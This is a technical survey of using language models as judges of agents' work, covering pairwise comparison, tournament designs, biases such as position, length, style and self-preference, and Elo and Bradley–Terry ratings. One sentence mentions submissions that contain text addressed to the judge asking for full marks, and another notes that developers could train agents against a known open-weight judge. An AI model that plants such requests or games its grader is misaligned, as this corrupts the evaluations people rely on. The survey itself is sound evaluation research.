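Some disagreements between the two orders are due to chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the same comparisons ten times without changing the order. One judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 92.5% of the prompts, but the other did so on only 76% to 82%.

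Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistent verdicts do less harm than their number suggests, because they occur mostly between submissions of similar quality, where a wrong verdict barely affects the overall ranking. A judge that often contradicts itself on such pairs may still rank a large group well. But a law firm choosing between two similar agents cares only about that pair, and the judge is more likely to be inconsistent there.

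### Separating submissions with the same score

Suppose a third agent writes memo C, which meets the same four criteria in the partner's rubric as memo A but also gets the debt right and explains how to obtain the largest customer's consent. Both memos score 85, but a judge comparing them could still prefer C.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much comparison helps when scores are tied. GPT-5 scored chat responses from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, the results were:

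| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row measures the judge's improvement over random choices as a share of the improvement that perfect choices would bring. Most of the benefit came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied but the reference labels favoured one response. Side-by-side comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these cases and was right 78.5% of the time.

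The 61.2% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. The benefit also didn't always appear when choosing the best of four responses on a limited budget. Landesberg took the reference labels from an existing data set without checking them against human votes.

Side-by-side comparison may be even more useful for benchmarks with an all-pass rule. In Harvey LAB-AA, most submissions score zero, and a comparison could show which of those are closest to usable.

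Comparing agents' work side by side can rank the agents, but it can't show whether any of their work is usable. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPval-AA with an Elo rating of 1866, on a scale where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 1600, so judges should prefer its work to DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. These ratings could be the same even if clients would have to redo both agents' work. Including a human professional's work in the comparisons would help, because the win rates would then show how often judges prefer an agent's work to a professional's.

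### Is comparison more reliable than scoring?

*Who can we trust?* (2026) repeats the common claim that comparisons tend to be more stable than separate scores and closer to human judgment. Whether this is true seems to depend on what the judge is assessing.

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested separate scoring and side-by-side comparison on pieces of advice. When judges scored each piece separately on two traits, they agreed on which of two pieces ranked higher 74.6% of the time. When they compared each piece with a human-written reference in both orders, they agreed 87.7% of the time. The study estimates that separate scores would need about seven calls per piece to reach a reliability of 0.8, while comparisons would need 1.6. For overall quality, separate scores had a reliability of 0.59 to 0.78, so by the same formula one to three calls would be enough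 to reach 0.8.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) examines where the advantage of comparison comes from. GPT-4o mini judged 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, based on their titles and abstracts. In one method, the model rated each paper from 1 to 10. In another, it made 1,160 comparisons between random pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings.

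Direct rating and Elo ranked the papers about equally well. Their rank correlations with the human reviewers' average scores were 0.422 and 0.410, respectively. But when Huang and Zhou counted scores of 6 or more as acceptances, direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that humans had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%.

This was because the model rated 97% of the papers between 6 and 8. It gave one paper a 7 although all three human reviewers had given it a 1. The Elo ratings didn't cluster this way, partly because Huang and Zhou rescaled them so that the worst paper got 1 and the best got 10. Rescaling spreads the scores out whether or not the comparisons are good.

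To separate the effect of where each method placed its scores from the effect of how it ranked the papers, the researchers moved each method's threshold until it rejected 59.5% of the 11,513 scored submissions, the same share as the human reviewers. This left the order of the papers unchanged but raised direct rating's agreement with the human decisions from a kappa of 0.004 to 0.112. Elo reached 0.079, with about four times as many calls. The advantage of comparison had come from where it placed the scores rather than from ranking the papers better.

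Direct rating also did well when given the same number of calls as Elo. The average of five ratings per paper had a correlation of 0.482 with the human scores, 0.07 higher than Elo's, though with 232 papers this difference could be due to chance. Averaging did not correct the inflated scores, because all five ratings were too high.

This is good evidence against assuming that comparison produces better rankings, but the test was narrow. GPT-4o mini is old and small, and it was given only abstracts. With two other models, the best method was different each time. None of the methods was accurate enough to use, because rejecting every paper would have been right more often than any of them on the full set. Side-by-side comparison may help more when current models judge complete files.

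### Differences that should not count

A judge that compares two submissions looks for differences and may find irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with pairs of chat answers from MT-Bench. They recorded which answer a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering. They instructed that model not to change the facts or correct any errors.

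The four judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored them separately. The three styles had almost the same effect.

A switch may be justified, since a clearer or more confident answer may be better for the reader. A second test avoids this objection by asking the judge to assess only whether the answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. Both answers in each pair followed every instruction, but one had a more persuasive style, so the correct result was a tie. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly.

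Assertive wording could distort a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed much less.

Landesberg treats ties as lost information, whereas Tripathi and colleagues treat them as correct answers. Both can be right, because most of the pairs in the first study differed in quality and those in the second did not. Comparing two pieces of work makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, which helps only if those differences matter. If two memos have the same rubric score, a judge comparing them might pick the one with better advice or merely the one with the more confident tone.

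The judges in the second study were open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and they gave their verdicts without extended reasoning. Newer judges may be harder to sway, so the 35% figure is evidence of a weakness in the method but may overstate how large that weakness is now.

### Who plays whom

With n agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs for each task. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, so comparing all of them on 100 tasks takes 19,000 comparisons. Other designs need far fewer:

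| Design | Comparisons per task | Total for 20 agents and 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 19,000 |
| Swiss tournament with five rounds | 5 × n/2 | 5,000 |
| One of the agents as fixed opponent | n − 1 | 1,900 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 1,900 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles every total. Adding a 21st agent would take 2,000 more comparisons if it were compared with every other agent, but only 100 if it were compared with a single fixed opponent.

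For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis instead samples matches. It first spreads them evenly over tasks, judges and opponents, and later chooses the matches that should add the most information about the ratings.

### Choosing a fixed opponent

An evaluation with a fixed opponent ranks two agents by how well each does against that opponent, without comparing them directly. This assumes that if A beats the opponent and the opponent beats B, then A would beat B, but model judges' verdicts don't always follow this pattern.

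In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of a fixed opponent affects model rankings. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, a total of 866,250 comparisons. From these results, they could work out the ranking that would come from using each model as the fixed opponent.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the strongest model, o3, was the worst opponent. The ranking based on comparisons with o3 had a Kendall correlation of 0.818 with the ranking from all pairs, where 1 means the two orders are identical. Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, reached 0.957. The weakest models also made poor opponents.

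Suppose one of 20 agents is the fixed opponent for the other 19, and there are no ties. If it beats all of them on a task, the result gives no information about how they rank against each other. If nine agents beat it and ten lose to it, the task separates each of the nine from each of the ten, which covers 90 of the 171 pairs that the 19 agents can form.

In the study, o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Some of these prompts still helped distinguish the other models from one another, because the judge also recorded how clear each win was. When two models were each compared with o3, a prompt distinguished between them 45% of the time on average. With o3 Mini, the most informative opponent, the average was 61%.

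The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Depending on the judge, the correlation with human rankings from Chatbot Arena was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best opponent than with the worst. When the judges compared all pairs, the correlation was 0.18 higher with the best judge than with the worst. These ranges slightly exaggerate the importance of the opponent, because the best and worst of 22 opponents will usually lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. The standard deviations are closer, at 0.057 across opponents with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and about 0.07 across judges.

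A typical fixed opponent did surprisingly well for so few comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3, the average correlation with the human ranking was 0.480. Using all pairs gave 0.495 but required about eleven times as many comparisons. The average fixed opponent needed around 600 prompts to catch up, however, and o3 was still well behind at that point.

Agent benchmarks usually have fewer tasks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many are needed to show that one model is better than another, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The first column below gives the better model's share of wins on the tasks where the two models get different results against the fixed opponent:

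| Better model's share | Tasks needed, most informative opponent | Tasks needed, o3 as opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 61 | 83 |

A benchmark with 100 tasks could therefore reliably detect only large differences, of roughly two to one.

Developers can test possible opponents before paying for a full run. In the study, a trial with ten prompts and at least three models was enough to identify the least informative opponents. The best opponent also depends on which agents are being compared. If they are all among the strongest, a model that is average overall will lose to every one of them and tell them apart no better than o3 did. As agents improve, developers have to replace the opponent, which makes old and new results harder to compare.

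For three agents or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair. Three agents make three pairs, so this takes no more comparisons than matching each agent with an outside opponent. A fixed opponent also makes sense when it is the main interest, such as the existing method that a new one is supposed to replace.

### Knockout and Swiss tournaments

A knockout tournament removes the need for a fixed opponent without requiring more comparisons. *VARCO Arena* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) runs a separate tournament for each prompt. It places the models in a new random bracket, advances the winner of each match, and fits Elo ratings to the results of all the matches. One tournament identifies only a champion, but over hundreds of prompts every model meets many different opponents.

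In a test of the method on 20 models and 500 prompts, the median rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.970 for the tournaments and 0.964 for comparison with a fixed opponent when GPT-4o was the judge. With GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.933 and 0.912. Two very small judges did better with the fixed opponent, though one of them produced almost random rankings with either method.

These gains are small, and the test probably favoured the tournaments. The fixed opponent was a March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was likely weaker than most of the 20 leading models tested. The later results on opponents suggest that a better-chosen opponent could have narrowed or closed the gap.

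Knockouts also divide the matches unevenly. With 20 agents, the winner plays four or five matches per task, while an agent that loses its first match plays only one. This gives more information about the best agents, which is useful for choosing a winner but less useful for measuring progress among weaker agents. The random bracket adds some noise as well.

In a Swiss tournament, no competitor is eliminated. The first round is random, and later rounds pair competitors with similar records while avoiding repeat matches. Huang and Zhou ran one on the 232 conference papers. After eight rounds, the correlation with the human scores was only 0.080, compared with 0.410 for Elo ratings from random pairs. The number of comparisons explains little of the difference, since the Swiss tournament used 928 and Elo used 1,160.

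Huang and Zhou suggest that eight rounds may have been too few, and that pairing similar papers may have formed local groups that didn't combine into a reliable overall ranking. The scoring may also have contributed. They ranked papers by their wins, ties and losses, so beating a strong paper counted no more than beating a weak one. A rating fitted to the same matches would have accounted for each opponent's strength.

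## Biases of model judges

A judge is biased if its verdict shifts with something irrelevant to the quality of the work. Random errors average out over many tasks, but a bias can favour the same agent every time, and then more tasks only make a wrong ranking look more certain. To isolate a bias, researchers change one irrelevant feature and keep everything else fixed:

| Bias | Test | Result if the judge is unbiased |
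|---|---|---|
| Position | Swap the two submissions | The same submission wins |
| Length | Add words but no content | The verdict stays the same |
| Style | Reword or reformat, keeping the facts | The verdict stays the same |
| Self-preference | Compare the judge's verdicts on its own family's work with those of other judges or humans | The verdicts match |
| Scale | Change the range or order of the grades | The ranking stays the same |

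Self-preference is the hardest bias to isolate, because nobody can change who wrote a submission without changing the submission. A submission may also contain text addressed to the judge, such as a request for full marks, and a judge that follows it isn't scoring the submission on its quality.

### Position

Norman and colleagues showed 21 model judges pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19, so Qwen chose the answer in one position in about 69% of its verdicts.

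A judge that favors neither position overall can still reverse individual verdicts when the answers are swapped, so the share of flipped verdicts matters too. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, tested three judges on pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The judges chose the first answer 61% to 66% of the time, and 30% to 36% of their decisive verdicts flipped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 44% for Qwen3 4B.

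The same judge's position bias can vary greatly with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points off balance in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, there were 908 pairs where its verdict depended on the order. It chose the second slot both times in 794 of them and the first slot both times in one.

The layout of the prompt can also affect which summary a judge chooses. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* tested four judges with the source article placed either before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and placement, the judge tended to choose the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders of the summaries on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, the figures were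 7% and 26%.

The researchers suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. Norman and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The median judge flipped 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench but 17% on JudgeBench, where finding the correct answer is harder. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, flipped less often there than on MT-Bench.

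The usual remedy is to randomise the order. Suppose agent A's work is better than B's on 70 of 100 tasks. On 30 tasks, spread evenly over A's and B's better work, the judge simply picks the first slot, and on the rest it is right. A's observed win rate then depends on the order:

| Order | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 79% |
| A always second | 49% |
| Random | 64% on average |
| Both orders, with a half-win if they disagree | 64% |

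Randomizing the order makes 30 verdicts random, which adds a standard error of 2.7 points. Judging both orders removes this noise, but neither method restores the true 70%, because the judge still cannot distinguish the competitors on those 30 tasks. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the effect of order within the rating model and separates it from the competitors' strength.

In the summary study, letting the judge declare a tie, on its own, made the two orders disagree more often in six of eight settings. Judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 used the option only once in 1,200 pairs, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. Combining the option with a written analysis of each summary worked better, cutting disagreement by 44% to 65% when judges assessed one criterion at a time. These judges also called half to two thirds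 of the pairs equal in both orders, and without human labels we can't tell whether they were right.

### Length

In the summary study, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs when the models had no length target. The winners were 13 to 14 words longer than the losers on average. The researchers then set a target of a tenth of the article's length, and a program sent drafts back until their word counts came within 10% of it. With this control, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

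The 17-point drop isn't all bias, since a reader might rightly prefer a summary whose extra 14 words add a fact. Judges may have learned to treat length as a sign of thoroughness, which it often is. They could also have learned the preference from people, who tend to rate longer summaries higher.

Recent measurements of length bias seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length, at most 0.01 for any of the 21 judges. They caution that this result comes from a single prompt and doesn't show that length bias is solved. It is also hard to interpret, because even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if better answers tend to be longer.

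To test for length bias, Kargi and Salinas looked only at pairs of answers that a judge had scored almost equally, where little besides length could decide the verdict. All eight judges favoured the longer answer, from 55% of the time for two Qwen models to 81% for Gemma 4 E4B. After accounting for how highly human voters rated each model, three judges still overrated models that wrote long answers, while the other five showed little or no such effect.

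Instead of limiting length, an evaluator can adjust for it statistically. A simple version fits the equation

log-odds that A wins = d + b × (length of A − length of B)

to many comparisons, where d is the difference between the agents at equal length and b is the effect of each extra word. The adjusted win rate is the one the equation predicts for equal lengths. Suppose A wins 65% of its comparisons with B and its memos are 500 words longer. The log-odds of 65% are 0.62. If the fit attributes 0.40 of this to the extra words, 0.22 remains, and A's adjusted win rate is 55%.

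However, the equation adjusts for length whether the extra words are padding or content. Memo C, from the Larkfield example, is longer than memo A partly because it explains how to obtain the largest customer's consent. The adjustment would take away some of the credit for that explanation. It would also favour memo A for being short, although A is short partly because it overlooks the lapsed insurance policy. The adjustment does the most harm on tasks such as due diligence, where the better agent often supplies more necessary detail.

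Estimating b from padded copies of the same memos would help, because b would then measure only the effect of padding. A word limit in the task avoids the need for statistics, but agents don't reliably follow one. In the summary study, between 7% and 60% of first drafts met the target, depending on the model.

### Style and formatting

Tripathi and colleagues isolated the effect of style by having another model reword losing answers without correcting their errors. Judges that compared answers directly often switched their preference to the reworded answer. Like length, confident wording and tidy headings often accompany good work, so a judge may rely on them instead when the substance is hard to check.

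Sometimes the prompt tells the judge to reward presentation. Kargi and Salinas had judges average six criteria, including clarity, which covered headings and lists where they help, and fluency, which covered good formatting. A judge that followed these instructions had to let presentation affect up to a third of the score. Whether that is a bias depends on what the evaluation is supposed to measure. Layout is part of a slide deck's quality, but it doesn't affect whether Larkfield's net debt is correct.

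Evaluators can ask the judge for separate verdicts on analysis and presentation, as Artificial Analysis does for AA-Briefcase, but a polished memo may still make its analysis look stronger than it is. Converting every submission to plain text removes more of the influence of style, along with any tables and charts the reader needs. A model could instead rewrite all submissions in one style, but it might correct or introduce errors.

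### Self-preference

A judge may pick its own answer 70% of the time because that answer is better 70% of the time, so measuring favouritism requires an independent assessment of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a reference judgment from the score that a judge gives its own response. If the judge gives itself 80 points and the reference is 74, the estimated bias is 6 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric didn't weaken this bias, and revealing each answer's author reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding authorship is not much of a safeguard.

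Even knowing the correct answer isn't enough to identify favouritism. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the alternatives. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this:

1. Take a question that the judge answered incorrectly and another model answered correctly.
2. Ask the judge to compare the two answers, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
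3. Replace the judge's answer with a third model's incorrect answer and repeat the comparison.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

On 50 multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5 72B had answered incorrectly, it voted for its own answer with a probability of 62%. When other models' wrong answers replaced its own, it voted for them with a probability of about 43%, so only about 19 points were favouritism. Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

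The uncorrected measure counted every vote for the judge's own wrong answer, so a judge that chose at random would have scored 50%. The bias still isn't negligible, because a 19-point bias could change a ranking. The average also combines judges that favoured themselves with others that did the opposite. Most of the judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer judges on yes-or-no criteria. They had 12 models solve programming problems and then judge whether each program would pass particular tests. Running the tests gave the correct verdicts. The measure was

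ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3 235B, at 0.8, showed no clear effect. GPT-5's self-preference is less serious in practice than its ratio suggests, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and it rarely passed other models' failures.

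A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but GPT-OSS-120B's fell to between 1 and 2 in the two hardest. Subtle mistakes may therefore explain much of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent favouritism, but not GPT-5's.

Self-preference can affect scores across a whole benchmark. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own replies about 4 points out of 100 higher than expected, given its general strictness and the majority vote of five other judges. Gemma 3 4B scored its own replies almost 11 points higher than expected, while the Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. In a separate test on instructions that a program could check, the bias was much stronger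 when judges compared answers directly than when they used rubrics.

The cause of self-preference is uncertain. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links it to how predictable a text is for the judge. Models can predict text like their own more easily. Pombal and colleagues found a stronger link with the judge's ability to recognise its own work than with predictability. Shared blind spots could add to the effect. If agent B misread the clause about Larkfield's largest customer, a judge built on the same model might misread it too.

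Judges can also favour other models from their own family, so excluding only the judge's own work isn't enough. This effect was small in Kargi and Salinas' data. On a ten-point scale, the eight judges scored models from their own family between 0.07 points lower and 0.29 points higher than other judges did.

### Panels and agreement

A panel of judges from different developers reduces self-preference because usually only one judge is related to the agent being scored. If each of three judges gives its own family 6 extra points, the average score of an agent from one of those families rises by 2 points, while an agent from a fourth developer gets no bonus. But if all three judges give long submissions 6 extra points, the average rises by the full 6. Giving more weight to reliable judges doesn't remove a bias that all the judges share.

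Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from different model families. The vote reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and it didn't lower accuracy. Including strong judges helped more than using judges from different families.

Studies that compare tools or prompts rather than models can deal with self-preference more simply, by using the same model in every system. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged answers from different systems that all used GPT-5.1, so any preference for its own writing favoured none of them.

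In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct judges without human labels by training their ratings to agree. Ten models answered the same prompts and judged all the answers, including their own. The models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it.

For each comparison, a small neural network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the prompt. It can learn to discount a verdict when the winner resembles what the judge would have written. The network adjusts both the result and how far that result moves the Elo ratings. Its training brings each judge's ratings closer to the average across all ten judges. After the correction, the deviations ranged from −15% to +4%.

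This assumes that greater agreement means greater accuracy, which depends on whether the judges' biases differ. Suppose an agent's true rating is 1500 and two judges rate it 1400 and 1600. Moving both halfway to their average gives 1450 and 1550, which halves the total error. But if three judges rate it 1500, 1600 and 1640, the same step gives 1540, 1590 and 1610. The judges now agree more, but their total error is still 240 points, and the judge that was correct is now 40 points too high. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share.

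Their results show that a correction can make judges agree more with each other but less with people. On 100 new prompts with human ratings, the full correction reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised the average correlation with the human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. When the researchers withheld the judge's own answer from the network, the spread fell by 66%, but the correlation dropped to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

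A plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings reached a correlation of 0.89, better than the corrected judges achieved individually. Averaging is therefore probably the better choice for anyone who has already run ten judges, although correlations based on only ten models are imprecise. The correction could still be useful for running a single judge cheaply after training. But the judge has to produce its own answer each time, which would be expensive for a due-diligence memo based on forty files.

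### The scoring scale

A judge's verdicts can also depend on the scoring scale. Kargi and Salinas had three judges score the same sample of about 5,000 pairs on several scales and converted the results into Elo ratings. Qwen3 32B's ratings differed from those based on human votes by an average of 31 Elo points when it scored from 1 to 10, and by 59 when it scored from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B did best on a scale from 0 to 5, so no scale suited every judge.

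This may be partly because judges tend to reuse a few numbers, so changing the range changes which differences their scores reflect. Scores and verdicts can also contradict each other. In 11.6% of decisive comparisons, the judge had given the lower score to the winner it chose.

The order of the grades in the prompt may also affect the judgment. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests rotating the list of grades so that each appears equally often in every position, then combining ten judgments. It also rotates the criteria when a prompt contains several. This balances out any preference for a position in the list, but multiplies the number of calls.

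To correct for the score range, Kargi and Salinas use human votes to estimate how likely people are to agree with the judge at each score difference. With this correction, changing the scale altered a judge's average error by only about 1 to 3 Elo points. However, the method requires human votes and informative score differences. On a set of French conversations, Qwen3.5 27B was hardly more likely to agree with people when its score differences were larger. The correction brought its ratings numerically closer to the human ones, but the rank correlation fell from 0.845 to 0.660.

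### Open-weight judges

The developer of a closed model can change or retire it without notice, and a change of judge can change a model's score considerably. Kargi and Salinas report that changing the judge on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models with a fixed opponent, lowered Gemini 2.5's win rate from 79% to 49% and moved it from second place to eighth.

Anyone can download an open-weight judge, keep that version and repeat the evaluation later. Such a judge need not be much less accurate than a closed one. The eight judges that Kargi and Salinas tested were all open-weight, and their rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 with rankings based on human votes. When a judge and a human both chose a winner in a pair, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time. Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, came close to the leading closed judges in Peng and colleagues' test of rubric grading.

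Open weights don't make a judge less biased. Kargi and Salinas measured preferences for the first answer and for longer answers, all in open-weight models. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, although its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable.

Keeping a judge fixed also takes some effort. Kargi and Salinas needed up to four data-centre GPUs for their larger judges and ran DeepSeek V3.2 through an outside service instead. Users of such a service depend on the provider's software and settings, even if the model's weights are public. Public weights also make it easier for developers to train agents against the exact judge that will grade them.

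## Turning comparisons into Elo ratings

Elo ratings turn the wins, losses and ties from a judge's pairwise comparisons of submissions into a ranking of agents. They link the difference between two agents' ratings to the probability that one beats the other. This takes into account the strength of each agent's opponents, which a simple count of wins ignores.

### Elo's update rule

Arpad Elo devised the system for chess players. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

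E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a 400-point lead gives 10/11, or 0.91. After a match in which A actually scores S,

new R_A = R_A + K(S − E)

The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction.

If K is 32 and both agents have 1,000 points, the winner scores 1 instead of the expected 0.5, so it gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points. An agent with 1,200 points has an expected score of 0.76 against one with 1,000, so it loses 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, if it is defeated, and gains only about 8 if it wins.

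The final ratings depend on the order of the matches. If A and B start at 1,000 and A wins the first match, they have 1,016 and 984 points. A is now the favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second match. B finishes about 3 points ahead, although each agent has won once.

The effect is larger over ten matches of which A wins six. A finishes 6 points behind B if it wins the first six and loses the last four, but 90 points ahead if it loses the first four and wins the last six.

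Elo gives recent results more weight, which suits a chess player who is improving or declining but not an agent whose underlying model stays the same and who may have finished all its submissions before the judge compares any of them. Playing more matches doesn't remove this weighting. With K = 32 and two evenly matched agents, each new match removes about 9% of the influence of all earlier results, so a result loses half its influence after about seven more matches. With a smaller K, earlier results lose influence more slowly, but the ratings take longer to move away from their starting values.

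*Elo Uncovered* (2023) reduced the effect of order by shuffling 1,000 results between two models up to 10,000 times and averaging the ratings. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) still applied the plain update rule to a model judge's comparisons of conference paper reviews. Its best AI system reached 1657, the top 1% of human reviewers 1316, and the average human reviewer 540. Gaps of several hundred points probably don't depend on match order. But two of the AI reviewers, at 1463 and 1558, were 95 points apart, and with a K of 32, order alone could produce a gap that large.

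### The Bradley–Terry fit

The Bradley–Terry model uses Elo's formula for win probabilities but treats each agent's strength as fixed. Instead of adjusting ratings after every match, it finds the set of ratings that makes all the results together most probable. It is easier to write with a strength π = 10^(R/400) for each agent, because then

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

If w_ij is the number of times agent i beat agent j, the logarithm of the probability of all the results, called the log-likelihood, is

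log L = Σ w_ij × log(π_i / (π_i + π_j))

The sum runs over all pairs in both directions. It uses only the number of wins, so the order of the matches doesn't matter.

Suppose A beats B 60 times in 100. If p is the probability that A wins, the log-likelihood is 60 log p + 40 log(1 − p). It is highest where 60/p = 40/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the rating gap is 400 log₁₀(1.5), about 70 points.

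If B also beats C 70 times in 100, B leads C by 147 points. A therefore leads C by about 218 points, and the Elo model predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

They may then meet and produce a different result. If A wins only 65 of 100 matches against C, no set of three ratings can match all the results, and the fit has to compromise:

| Result | Observed | Fitted |
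|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 55% |
| B beats C | 70% | 65% |
| A beats C | 65% | 70% |

At the best fit, each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A won 60 + 65 = 125 matches, and the fitted percentages also give 55 + 70 = 125. The differences within each pairing may be chance, or they may mean that a single strength doesn't describe these agents well.

With more than two agents, a computer finds the strengths by repetition. In the version that *RankJudge* (2026) uses, every strength starts at some value, and each round replaces it with

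new π_i = wins of i / Σ (n_ik / (π_i + π_k))

where n_ik is the number of matches between i and k, and the sum runs over i's opponents. If A and B are the only agents and both start at 1, A's new strength is 60 / (100/2) = 1.2 and B's is 0.8. Their ratio is already 1.5, the final answer. Larger groups need more rounds.

Elo's rule and the Bradley–Terry fit are closely related. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Elo's update as a small step towards a higher log-likelihood after each match, with K as the step size. Such steps make ratings easy to update when new results arrive, as *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) explains, but an evaluator who already has all the results doesn't need this. Chiang and colleagues replaced Elo's rule with the Bradley–Terry model on Chatbot Arena because Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise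 Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports both because Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches.

If one agent wins every match, the fit has no finite solution, because a larger rating gap always makes the results more probable. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) shows that the same happens if the agents form two groups and the first group wins every match between them. To keep the gap finite, the paper adds an imaginary opponent against which every agent has one win and one loss. If A beats B 100 times out of 100, this gives a gap of about 830 points, but the number comes largely from the imaginary matches.

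One-sided results occur in practice. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared models on a benchmark of research proposals. GPT-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on 180 of 200 tasks and lost on 4, with no clear winner on the other 16. They had decided in advance to rely on the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them, if one model won almost every comparison with another.

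### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, so evaluators have to add a rule. The simplest is to count a tie as half a win for each agent. Another is to drop ties from the fit, as *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) does. A third is to extend the model with a parameter ν that describes how readily the judge declares a tie. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, compare two such extensions:

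- Rao–Kupper: P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B)
- Davidson: P(A wins) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_Aπ_B))

In both, B's probability of winning has the same form as A's, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Ties are most likely between agents of equal strength.

The choice can change a rating gap considerably. Suppose A wins 40 of 100 comparisons, B wins 20, and 40 are ties:

| Treatment of ties | A's lead |
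|---|---|
| Half a win for each agent | 70 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 85 points |
| Davidson | 120 points |
| Ties left out | 120 points |

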